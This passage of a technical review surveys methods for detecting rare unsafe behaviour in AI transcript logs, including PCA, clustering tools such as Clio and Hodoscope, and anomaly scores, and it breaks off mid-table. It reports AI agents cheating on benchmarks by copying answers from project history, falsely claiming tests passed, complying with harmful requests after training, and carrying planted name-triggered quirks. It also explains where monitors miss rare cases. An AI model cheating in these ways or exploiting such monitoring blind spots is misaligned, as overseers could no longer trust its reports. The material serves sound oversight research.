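An overlap of 1 means the component points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular to that direction. For the invented dataset, the threshold is √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1.

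| Unsafe share | Unsafe items | Added variance, in units of σ² | Squared overlap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.15% | 150 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 100 | just under 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |

In a dataset of 100,000 transcripts, PCA can detect an unsafe behaviour only if it appears in at least about 0.1% of them, or about 100 transcripts. PCA therefore misses the one-in-10,000 behaviour, despite its large displacement. More data helps only slowly. To find that behaviour, PCA would need more than ten million transcripts, about 1,000 of them unsafe. The number of unsafe transcripts PCA needs grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

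These results assume that d and n are both large and that the noise is independent and Gaussian, with equal variance in every dimension. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for a real dataset of fixed size, the probability of losing the direction rises gradually, with no sharp cut-off. The threshold also disappears if d stays small while n grows without limit.

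Unequal variance is the more serious problem for transcripts. Topic, language and length probably account for far more variance in most embeddings than any rare behaviour does. An unsafe direction with 20% more variance than the noise would pass the threshold in the invented dataset, but an analyst who keeps 50 components would discard it if 50 topic directions had more variance. For real logs, the formula therefore probably underestimates how much variance an unsafe direction needs to be kept.

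PCA works when the dimension is low and the group is not too rare. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) applied it to 5,050 financial records with 30 measurements each, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept the frauds mostly separate from the rest. For these records, the formula requires a displacement of only about 2.8σ, compared with 6.7σ if each record had 1,000 measurements. The test set was also easier than the full dataset because about 1% of its records were fraudulent, compared with 0.172% in the full dataset.

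### Random projection

Random projection shortens vectors by multiplying them all by the same matrix of random numbers, without using variance. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that such a projection can approximately preserve all the distances between items, and that the number of dimensions it needs depends on the number of items and the error allowed, not on the original dimension. The guarantee is weak at the sizes considered here, because a standard version of the bound requires about 2,700 dimensions to keep every squared distance among 100,000 items within 20%, more than the invented dataset has to begin with.

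Random projection affects rare and common groups equally, so it is no more likely to remove a rare behaviour than a common one, but it does weaken the signal from both. Projecting from 1,000 dimensions to 100 leaves the noise in each remaining dimension unchanged but reduces a displacement of 10σ to about 3.2σ on average. The method's main advantage is that it takes little compute and doesn't need to be fitted to the data.

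### Neighbour maps: t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers often use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to plot a dataset in two dimensions. Both try to keep each item's near neighbours close to it. t-SNE first uses a bell curve to convert the distances from each item to all the others into probabilities. A setting called perplexity determines the width of the curve, and so roughly how many neighbours count. t-SNE then places the items on a plane, computes similar probabilities there with a heavier-tailed curve, and moves the items to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities.

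The resulting maps can reveal patterns nobody was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues mention a map of research abstracts that showed clusters of retracted papers. They see such maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should test by other means.

Distances on the map are unreliable, however. Bergam and colleagues prove that any t-SNE picture of well-separated clusters could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, because adding the same constant to all squared distances in the data leaves the picture unchanged. This can be useful, since high-dimensional noise adds roughly a constant to every squared distance, but it also means that a wide gap on the map may correspond to a tiny difference in the data.

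t-SNE distorts the position of outliers more, and outliers matter most in a search for rare behaviours. It gives every item a minimum total weight of neighbours, which draws even isolated items towards the others. Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far out any t-SNE map can place a single point. In the fraud data, PCA kept the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, but t-SNE mixed them together. When the researchers added 1,100 outliers to embeddings of 2,225 news articles, t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters. By contrast, adding 220 points placed to disrupt the neighbour structure halved a standard measure of cluster separation. Their preliminary experiments with UMAP suggest that it has some of the same faults.

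In the invented dataset, noise in 1,000 dimensions also puts all items at nearly the same distance from one another. For a typical unsafe item, a few hundred ordinary items would be closer than the nearest of the other nine unsafe ones, so even a map that preserved every neighbourhood perfectly would scatter the ten unsafe items among the rest.

### Known cases and discarded residuals

The original vectors still contain the information that PCA loses, and a few known cases can recover it. Suppose an evaluator has confirmed five of the ten unsafe items in the invented dataset. The difference between their average and the average of the ordinary items estimates the direction in which unsafe items are displaced. The estimate is poor because its random error is about 14σ long, while the true displacement is only 10σ. New unsafe items would still lie about 5.8σ from the ordinary average along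 the estimated direction. A cut-off at 4σ would catch about 96% of them, with about three false alarms among 100,000 ordinary items.

A direction learned from labelled examples in this way is a supervised direction, and activation probes refine this idea. A supervised direction works only if new cases differ from ordinary items in the same way as the known ones, and it can't be used to find a behaviour that nobody has seen.

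An evaluator with no known cases can at least keep the residual, which is the part of each vector that the chosen components do not reproduce. If PCA has dropped the unsafe direction, the residual contains the whole displacement. Its length is a simple but weak anomaly score here. With 50 components kept, about one ordinary item in 80 would have a longer residual than a typical unsafe item. The typical unsafe item would therefore rank well above average but behind more than a thousand harmless ones.

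### Sparse features

The unsafe items would be much easier to find if their displacement were all in one coordinate. In the invented dataset, that coordinate's variance would still rise by only 1%, which is within sampling error. But ten of its values would lie around 10σ, while the 100 million ordinary values in the dataset would probably all lie within about 6σ, so anyone who checked the extreme values would notice the ten. If the same displacement is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, each coordinate shifts by only 0.3σ and no single value stands out.

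Statisticians have used this kind of sparsity to improve PCA. One method described in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013) selects a subset of coordinates, then finds the main direction within it. This can succeed where ordinary PCA fails, provided the true direction involves few coordinates. Directions in raw activations rarely do, because language models tend to spread a concept over many coordinates.

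A sparse autoencoder tries to supply it. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer vector a, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from a:

a = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Va + c.

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c to make x̂ close to x, while penalising the number or size of active entries. The function f sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of a is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as text about dogs or a model apologising.

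In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test such features as a replacement for ordinary embeddings. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an existing sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to the activations at layer 50, and use each feature's maximum value over the tokens as one coordinate of the text's vector. A language model labels the features by comparing passages where they are active with passages where they are not.

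In their most relevant test for rare behaviours, the researchers added texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang, to 10,000 ordinary texts. The added texts made up between 0.1% and 1% of the total. The researchers recovered the planted pairings by looking for pairs of features that have unrelated labels but occur together much more often than expected by chance. A language model that read the same collection in ten batches, looking for each of four pairings, succeeded in one of 40 attempts when the added texts made up 0.2% of the collection, and in 19 of 40 when they made up 1%.

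This is good evidence that sparse features can retain a signal from ten texts in 10,000. It is weaker evidence that they help discover an unknown signal, because the researchers picked out the relevant pairs using keywords from the known answers. An evaluator without those keywords would also have to read through the other candidates.

A second experiment comes closer to real discovery because nobody specified the behaviour, a harmless one, in advance. In a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open model, the method found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in responses. This was because many solutions ended with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase and sometimes added it to answers to programming questions.

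Sparse features also helped to find texts that show a given behaviour. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned texts about loops, while the sparse features returned responses that repeated themselves. Retrieval was scored by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant texts are ranked near the top. On model responses, the sparse features scored 0.418, compared with 0.373 for the strongest embedding baseline. On user prompts, they scored lower than the baseline, at 0.361 against 0.412. Combining the two rankings scored higher than either alone, at 0.476 for responses and 0.470 for prompts.

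The method for comparing two datasets is less suited to rare behaviours. It counts how many texts activate each feature and discards differences below three percentage points. If a new model deceived users in one response in 1,000 and its predecessor never did, the difference would be only 0.1 percentage points, far below the cut-off. However, the method found larger differences between models than language-model baselines did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

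Only 61,521 of this autoencoder's features have descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that released it, removed many harmful features. Those are presumably the ones a search for unsafe behaviour would need most. The service also accepts at most 2,048 tokens per text, so an evaluator would have to cut a long agent run into many pieces.

Even when the relevant features exist, they may have little influence on the overall similarity between texts. On a synthetic set of 960 news paragraphs, Jiang and colleagues separated positive from negative items by keeping only the features related to sentiment. On real Twitter posts with sentiment and emotion labels, they found no selection of features that reproduced the labels. General-purpose embeddings also failed, but models trained specifically for sentiment or emotion did well. Jiang and colleagues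 suggest that an autoencoder may learn many features for sadness and few for surprise, so that grouping by similarity separates kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. A rare unsafe behaviour with a single feature could be missed in the same way, even if that feature were active in every instance of the behaviour, so counting how often individual features occur is a useful addition to comparing whole vectors.

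## Grouping transcripts to find behaviours nobody listed

Fifty similar odd transcripts, seen side by side, are harder to dismiss than one. Clustering algorithms group nearby vectors without anyone having to describe the behaviour first, so they suit discovery better than estimation.

The usual procedure has four steps. First, an embedding model converts each transcript, or a language model's summary of it, into a vector. Second, an algorithm groups the vectors. Third, a language model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title. Finally, people scan the titles and read transcripts from the groups that look suspicious.

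### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that made this procedure well known. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Clio first extracts "facets" of each conversation, such as its language or the task the user requested. It embeds each conversation's summary for one facet, groups the summaries with the k-means algorithm, and has Claude title each group. It then groups the groups, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations was estimated to cost $48.81, assuming about 100 per group.

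To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with few users or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which presents an attack on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum size. Anthropic does not apply this rule in safety investigations.

In those investigations, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts. Anthropic also looked for groups where its safety classifiers disagreed with a separate harmfulness score from Claude. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

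Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. In 200 conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations. Across 183 groups, an average of 3% of conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, it assigned 84% correctly.

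These are good results for a map of common uses, but they provide little evidence about rare behaviours. The categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each, and the researchers supplied the category names for the final assignment. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### How clustering loses small groups

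In the k-means algorithm, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k points, called centroids, among the data. It then assigns each item to its nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the average of its items, repeating these two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between items and their centroids, but a small group contributes little to that total.

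Suppose N ordinary items form one cluster, with standard deviation σ along its widest direction, and m unsafe items lie at a distance δ from its centre. An extra centroid placed on the unsafe items would lower the total by about mδ². The same centroid could instead split the ordinary items in half, which would lower the total by about 0.64Nσ² if they follow a bell curve. The unsafe items therefore get their own centroid only if

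m/N > 0.64 σ²/δ².

Rare items displaced by 10σ must make up at least 0.64% of a cluster, or 64 items in 10,000, to get their own centroid. At 5σ, they must make up at least 2.5%, or 250 items in 10,000. Below these thresholds, the clustering groups them with the ordinary items.

Using more clusters helps, because a single unsafe item at 10σ would qualify in a cluster of 100. But if ten million conversations were split into groups of 100, people would have 100,000 titles to read. The formula also describes the best possible solution, but k-means usually starts from random centroids and can settle on a worse one.

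When a few unsafe conversations are absorbed into a larger group, the group's title makes them even harder to find. Suppose five of the 100 conversations in a group are unsafe and the naming model reads 20 at random. There is a 68% chance that the sample includes at least one unsafe conversation, but an accurate title would still describe the other 95.

Density-based clustering does not force every item into a group. The most common version for text is HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise). For each item, it finds the core distance, which is the distance to the item's kth nearest neighbour (k is a different setting here). *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) gives the distance HDBSCAN then uses between items a and b:

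max{d(a, b), core(a), core(b)}.

This pushes items in sparse regions away from everything else. HDBSCAN links all the items into a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then cuts the longest links first, splitting the data into smaller and smaller groups. It keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of cut-off distances.

A rare behaviour can form its own cluster only if it appears in enough transcripts to reach the minimum cluster size. *Discovering key topics from short, real-world medical inquiries via natural language processing* (2020) explains that HDBSCAN accepts a split only if both pieces reach this minimum. A smaller piece drops out of its parent cluster. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (2024) notes that even dense regions are treated as noise if they contain too few points. Ten nearly identical unsafe transcripts would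 therefore count as noise if the minimum were 15.

*Top2Vec* (2020), a method for finding topics in documents, got its best results with a minimum cluster size of 15. If a behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 transcripts, an evaluator would need 1.5 million transcripts to expect 15 cases. Reading the unclustered transcripts instead is rarely practical. HDBSCAN consistently left 30–60% of the medical inquiries unclustered, and the same rate would leave at least 450,000 of the 1.5 million transcripts to read.

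Lowering the minimum group size recovers small groups, but most of them may consist of near-duplicate transcripts. METR's collection has many transcripts for each task, so a minimum of five would probably produce many groups of ordinary runs of the same task.

### Topic outweighs conduct

Even a fairly common behaviour may not form its own group if it occurs across many topics. Suppose changing a transcript's topic moves it a distance D in the embedding, and changing its conduct from honest to deceptive moves it a distance δ. A deceptive answer about tax is then δ from an honest answer about tax but D from a deceptive answer about gardening. If δ is smaller than D, clustering puts the two tax answers together. If 200 deceptive transcripts are spread evenly over 1,000 topic groups, most groups contain none and few contain more than one.

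Raw records of a coding agent's actions can group by codebase, so a search for a function in one project ends up far from the same kind of search in another. To avoid this, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each action as two short lines without project names, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose. Clio's facets offer similar control. A question about the user's task will group conversations by task, so an evaluator interested in the model's conduct has to ask about conduct instead.

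A summary helps only if it preserves the difference between good and bad conduct. If the summariser accepted a calculator-hacking model's account of its actions, it would write "searched the web" and the case would be grouped with thousands of real searches. But the summariser does not have to recognise the conduct as wrong. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using `git log` to retrieve the answer from a project's history, Claude called this "a routine investigation step". A summary that only recorded that the agent looked through the history would still allow such cases to be grouped for a person to judge.

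### Comparing two models or two periods

Another way to control for topic is to compare two sets of transcripts that cover the same topics. If two models attempt the same tasks, the tasks contribute roughly equally to both sets, so their effects largely cancel out in the comparison.

Hodoscope embeds the action summaries, places them on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, and estimates each model's density of points at every location. For K models, the score for model g at location p is

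Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p),

where f is the estimated density and the sum covers every other model h. A high score marks actions that are common for this model and uncommon for the rest. The system then suggests a reading order that favours high scores and avoids actions close to those already chosen.

Commit0 is a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 on this benchmark had a distinctive patch of commands that read the project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Scores for four other models fell by about 12 percentage points each.

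Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and a set of SWE-bench runs in which the coding model iQuest could find fixes in the project history. On ImpossibleBench, they compared GPT-5's runs on the impossible tasks with its runs on the original tasks.

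| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Comparison mattered mainly on ImpossibleBench, where the result without it had a standard deviation of 72 across runs. HDBSCAN ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. The researchers used the true labels to choose its best cluster size for each benchmark, but it still did worse than random reading on SWE-bench.

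None of these behaviours was very rare. Cheating made up 1.1% of the actions on ImpossibleBench and 2.0% on SWE-bench, more than a thousand times as often as one in 100,000. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The signal also weakens if every model misbehaves equally often.

Sampling noise explains much of the difficulty. Suppose an evaluator compares equally large samples from an old and a new model, and a behaviour occurs ten times, always in the new one. If those cases fall in a group with about 1,000 ordinary transcripts from each model, they add ten to the new model's count, but chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by around √2,010, or 45. Even a group containing only the ten cases is weak evidence. Chance would produce a group of ten transcripts all from the new model about once in 1,024 such groups,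 so an evaluator with thousands of small groups should expect a few.

The same method can compare two months of logs from one model, but users bring different tasks each month, so a difference between the months may reflect the topics rather than the model's behaviour. The evaluator can match conversations by topic before comparing them. When comparing two models, it is cleaner to give both the same prompts and compare their responses to each one.

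### Grouping the changes made by training

Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses paired responses to find behaviours that appeared during training. It studies OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and the training makes the model favour responses like the accepted ones.

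For each test prompt p, the researchers collected a response r₀ from the model before DPO and r₁ from the model after it. They ran both through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted:

v(p) = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).

In this behaviour-change vector, much of what the two responses share, including their topic, cancels out. The researchers computed a similar vector for each training example by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the accepted one's. They then built a matrix with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training example. Each entry is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

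Two prompts on unrelated topics have similar rows if the same training examples push the model towards both changes. To group the rows, Xiao and Aranguri used Ward's method, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster centres. For clusters a and b, with sizes n and centres c, the addition is

n_a n_b/(n_a + n_b) × ‖c_a − c_b‖².

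They grouped the columns in the same way. Merging a small cluster into another adds little within-cluster variance, so Ward's method can lose small clusters, as k-means does. But it produces a full tree of merges, so a reader can look for a small group below the level where it was merged into a larger one.

Xiao and Aranguri drew 350 prompts from LMSYS, a dataset of real conversations, and 350 training examples. For clarity, they displayed only rows and columns with at least one similarity above 0.4. Four groups stood out:

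- Prompts where the later model had learned to put titles in bold.
- Short greetings that now received longer replies.
- Harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model refused and the later one obeyed. The matching training examples wrongly favoured obeying harmful requests.
- Training examples that correctly favoured refusal, and had negative similarity to those same harmful prompts.

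Separate tests confirmed the changes. The number of bold markers grew from about 1.1 to 6.1 per response, and replies to greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. The third group led the researchers to a behaviour they call distractor-triggered compliance. The model refused a harmful request made on its own, but sometimes obeyed if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 responses each, 7.6% of responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO.

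To test the cause, the researchers built a vector from 150 new prompts that triggered the behaviour, ranked all 378,341 training examples by similarity to it, and retrained the model without the top 30,000. The harmful rate fell to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% when they removed 30,000 examples at random. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 reduced it to 1.7%, but made the model somewhat worse at mathematics.

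This is unusually strong evidence that a group found by clustering corresponds to a real behaviour. The same groups reappeared in eight more samples of 500 prompts and 500 training examples, and the method found a different harmful behaviour in OLMo 3. However, the method requires the training data and the model from before DPO, which few developers release. The prompts must also trigger the behaviour. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers it, a sample of 350 prompts has a 0.35% chance of including such a prompt.

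### Docent and language-model grouping

Newer tools use language models for more of the grouping. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) describes a system for analysing agent transcripts from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's earlier documentation, *Welcome to Docent*, directed new users to "search and clustering" as soon as they had loaded their data. A user wrote a query, such as "cases of cheating", a language model checked every run against it, and Docent grouped the matches.

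This is discovery within a category the user has already chosen. It works well for finding faults in a test. In a set of hacking exercises called InterCode, Docent identified software packages that agents needed but did not have. Transluce reports that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Less predictably, Docent also found that GPT-4o had begun to write nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures.

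Docent's documentation now advises against using search and clustering as a primary workflow and keeps the old page for people with saved searches. Transluce recommends a plugin through which a coding agent writes an "Analysis Plan". Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a plan that begins with a database query to select runs. A language model then reads each run separately and records what it finds. In the last step, called "reduce", a single model call groups all the findings. The new workflow therefore still includes clustering, as a step that the user can inspect and rerun.

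Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents analysis plans as a way to make coding agents' findings easier to trust. The agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, so a plan shows each query, prompt and result for a person to check. This makes a finding easier to verify, but it is not evidence that the new workflow finds more rare behaviours.

Some recommended uses of grouping select against rare behaviours. Transluce's *Docent Agent* includes an example request for failures that are "actionable" and "prevalent", with instructions to divide each group until the categories are specific enough to act on. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from real agent sessions in a similar way. One model extracts possible misbehaviour from 20,000 sessions, a stronger model groups equivalent findings, and people select the groups that recur. This produces useful categories, such as claiming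 that tests passed without running them, but excludes any behaviour seen only once.

The reduce step also has a size limit, since a million findings will not fit into one model call. If they are split into batches, each batch may contain only one case of a rare behaviour, or none. Similarly, when a language model read Jiang and colleagues' collection in batches, it usually missed the rarer planted patterns.

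### Testing a discovery method

Planting behaviours at known prevalence directly tests how much a method misses, which a list of its discoveries does not show. An evaluator could add 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 transcripts of an unsafe behaviour to 100,000 ordinary ones, run the whole procedure, and give the output to reviewers who don't know what to look for and have a fixed amount of reading time. Recall for each number of planted transcripts is the share of trials in which reviewers identify the behaviour.

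The planted cases need varied wording, because copies of one template would cluster too easily. Each behaviour should appear in two forms, one confined to a single topic and one spread over many, because methods that find the first may miss the second. The designers should include some collections with no planted behaviour, so that they can count false leads, and should fix all settings before the test. Zhong and colleagues come close to fixing settings in advance. They adjusted their summary prompt on a few harmless ImpossibleBench actions and changed nothing for the other two benchmarks.

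Each group size needs more than one trial. If reviewers find groups of ten transcripts in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for recall still runs from 27% to 73%. The trials should use different behaviours, because recall on 20 versions of one behaviour is weak evidence of recall on another.

The evaluator also checks whether the groups are stable by repeating the clustering with different random seeds, samples and settings, then measuring how much each group overlaps with its closest match in the other runs. An average over all groups would be misleading because large groups can be stable while small ones appear in some runs and not in others. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran HDBSCAN with 980 combinations of settings on responses to each of 12 prompts. The number of clusters varied with the settings, but HDBSCAN nearly always found several.

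A group can be stable without being a distinct kind of behaviour. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, warns that clustering can produce reliable centroids even when the data are continuous. Conversations may well be continuous, as Tamkin and colleagues describe them. This does little harm to discovery, which only needs groups to bring similar cases together, but it means that the number of clusters is not a count of behaviours.

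Measuring recall by group size would also test OpenAI's assumption that an audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times. If a method finds groups of ten in only half of trials, it has an even chance of missing a new behaviour with ten cases in the sample.

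## Scoring transcripts by how unusual they are

An anomaly score measures how far a transcript departs from a reference set of normal transcripts. It can pick out a single case, whereas clustering can find a behaviour only when several similar cases form a group. The evaluator scores every transcript and reads the most unusual ones first. Nobody has to describe the behaviour in advance, but the method works only if unsafe transcripts are more unusual than nearly all harmless ones.

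### Three anomaly scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item lies from the average of the reference set, scaling each direction by how much the reference items vary in it. If μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ its covariance matrix, the squared distance of an item x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Correlations can change the result a lot. Suppose the length of an agent run and its number of tool calls have a correlation of 0.9, so long runs usually contain many calls. A run two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1, which is ordinary. A run two standard deviations above average in length but two below in tool calls has a distance of about 8.9, although neither value is remarkable on its own.

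Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance from an item to its kth nearest item in the reference set. They suit reference sets that contain several separate topics, where the overall average may lie in an empty region. But items in a loosely packed topic are always far from their neighbours, so a single cut-off would flag too many of them. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around an item with the density around its neighbours. With core(b) for the distance from b to its own kth neighbour, the density at a is

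dens(a) = 1 / average of max{d(a, b), core(b)},

where the average covers a's k nearest neighbours b. Then

LOF(a) = (average of dens(b) over those neighbours) / dens(a).

A value near 1 means that the data around a is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a value of 3 means that it is about a third as dense.

An isolation forest uses no distances. It builds many trees, each from a small random sample of the reference set, typically 256 items. A tree picks a random coordinate and a random cut-off, splits the items in two, and repeats this on each part until every item is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual items tend to end up alone after few splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits for x, and c(m) is the average for an ordinary item in a sample of m, the score is

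s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(m)).

An item of average depth scores 0.5, and one that is alone after half as many splits scores 0.71.

### Choosing the reference set

The safest reference set is made of transcripts that someone has checked. Often the evaluator has only the log itself and has to hope that it contains too few unsafe transcripts to matter. Whether a few unsafe transcripts matter depends on which score the evaluator uses.

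The Mahalanobis distance of unsafe items depends on their share of the reference data, because they shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance in their own direction. For items displaced by ten standard deviations, the squared distance in that direction would be 100 if the reference data contained no unsafe items. It is still about 99 if one reference item in 10,000 is unsafe, but falls to 49 if 1% are and to 8 if 10% are.

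Nearest-neighbour scores depend on how many similar unsafe items are in the reference set. If k is 5, five near-copies of an unsafe transcript are enough to make a sixth look normal, even in a reference set of ten million. An isolation forest is less affected by rare contamination. If one item in 10,000 is unsafe, about 97% of the 256-item samples used to build its trees contain no unsafe items. When a sample contains several similar unsafe items, separating them takes extra splits, which lowers their scores.

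### Distances in high dimension

These scores can perform badly even with a perfect reference set. In the invented dataset, ten of the 100,000 transcripts are unsafe, and each transcript is represented by 1,000 numbers. An ordinary transcript's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 1,000 random terms, with an average of 1,000σ² and a standard deviation of √2,000 σ², or about 45σ². An unsafe transcript's 10σ displacement adds 100σ², or only about 2.2 standard deviations.

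About 1.5% of ordinary transcripts, or 1,460, would therefore lie further out than a typical unsafe one, slightly more than with the PCA residual. Someone who read every transcript beyond that point would find about five of the ten unsafe ones, along with those 1,460 harmless ones. They would find unsafe transcripts about 34 times as often as by reading at random, but nearly all the transcripts they read would be harmless, despite an AUROC of about 0.93.

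The underlying effect is now known as distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) showed in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest item approaches the distance to the farthest as the dimension increases. They observed this with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. In the invented dataset, a typical ordinary item is about 41σ from its nearest neighbour and about 48σ from the farthest item. A typical unsafe item is about 42σ from its nearest neighbour, so its neighbour score is barely higher than an ordinary item's.

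High dimension also distorts which items are neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. In 2009, Radovanović and colleagues showed that this count becomes very skewed as the dimension rises. A few items, called hubs, appear in a great many neighbour lists. The average count is always k, so most other items must appear in fewer than k lists, and some in none.

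Hubs arise because an item slightly closer to the centre is also slightly closer, on average, to every other item. If an item in the invented dataset has a squared distance of 910σ² from the mean, two standard deviations below average, its squared distance to other items averages 1,910σ² instead of 2,000σ². This 90σ² difference is large because the squared distances from any one item have a standard deviation of only about 77σ². Harmless items further out appear in few nearest-neighbour lists and can look isolated. An unsafe item's nearest neighbours are mostly ordinary hubs.

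Isolation forests have a different problem, which is that each tree tests few coordinates. Trees built from 256 items usually stop after eight splits, so the path to any item tests at most eight of the 1,000 coordinates. Even if the whole displacement of the unsafe items were in one coordinate, fewer than 1% of trees would test it on the path to an unsafe item.

### Intrinsic dimension and the covariance matrix

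Real embeddings may be easier to work with, because their coordinates are correlated. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If ordinary items varied in only 20 directions, their squared distances would average 20σ² with a standard deviation of 6.3σ², and an extra 100σ² would stand out by nearly 16 standard deviations. For data with variance λᵢ along the ith principal component, a useful measure of the effective dimension is

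(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This helps ordinary distances more than it helps the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales every direction to the same variance. Hundreds of directions of faint noise then count as much as the 20 important ones. Keeping only the leading components fixes this but, as with PCA, may discard the direction in which unsafe items differ. The rescaling is useful when ordinary items hardly vary in that direction, because even a small difference is then many standard deviations.

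The Mahalanobis distance also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which for 1,000 coordinates has 500,500 distinct entries. With fewer than 1,000 reference items, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed. With 2,000 items the matrix can be inverted, but the estimate is poor. If the true variance were the same in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value. An item that differed from the average along one of the underestimated directions could have a squared distance up to 12 times the correct value. With 100,000 items, the estimated variances would range only from about 0.81 to 1.21 times the true value.

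Evaluators rarely have that many trusted transcripts, so they simplify the covariance matrix. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. A cruder method ignores correlations and keeps only the variance of each coordinate. It needs far fewer transcripts but would miss the long transcript with few tool calls.

### Unusual processing inside a model

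Only experiments can show whether these scores work better on real activations than on the invented data. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the scores to a model's internals to flag responses produced in an unusual way, even when the text looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on models with a planted quirk in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob.

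The reference set contained easy questions under four Alice-like names. The test set contained harder questions under twelve other names of each kind, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a familiar name. On many tasks, detection was much worse with this variety of names than with just Alice and Bob.

Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, and LOF had 0.846 and 0.762. The scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean and the best result among all the detectors.

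| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
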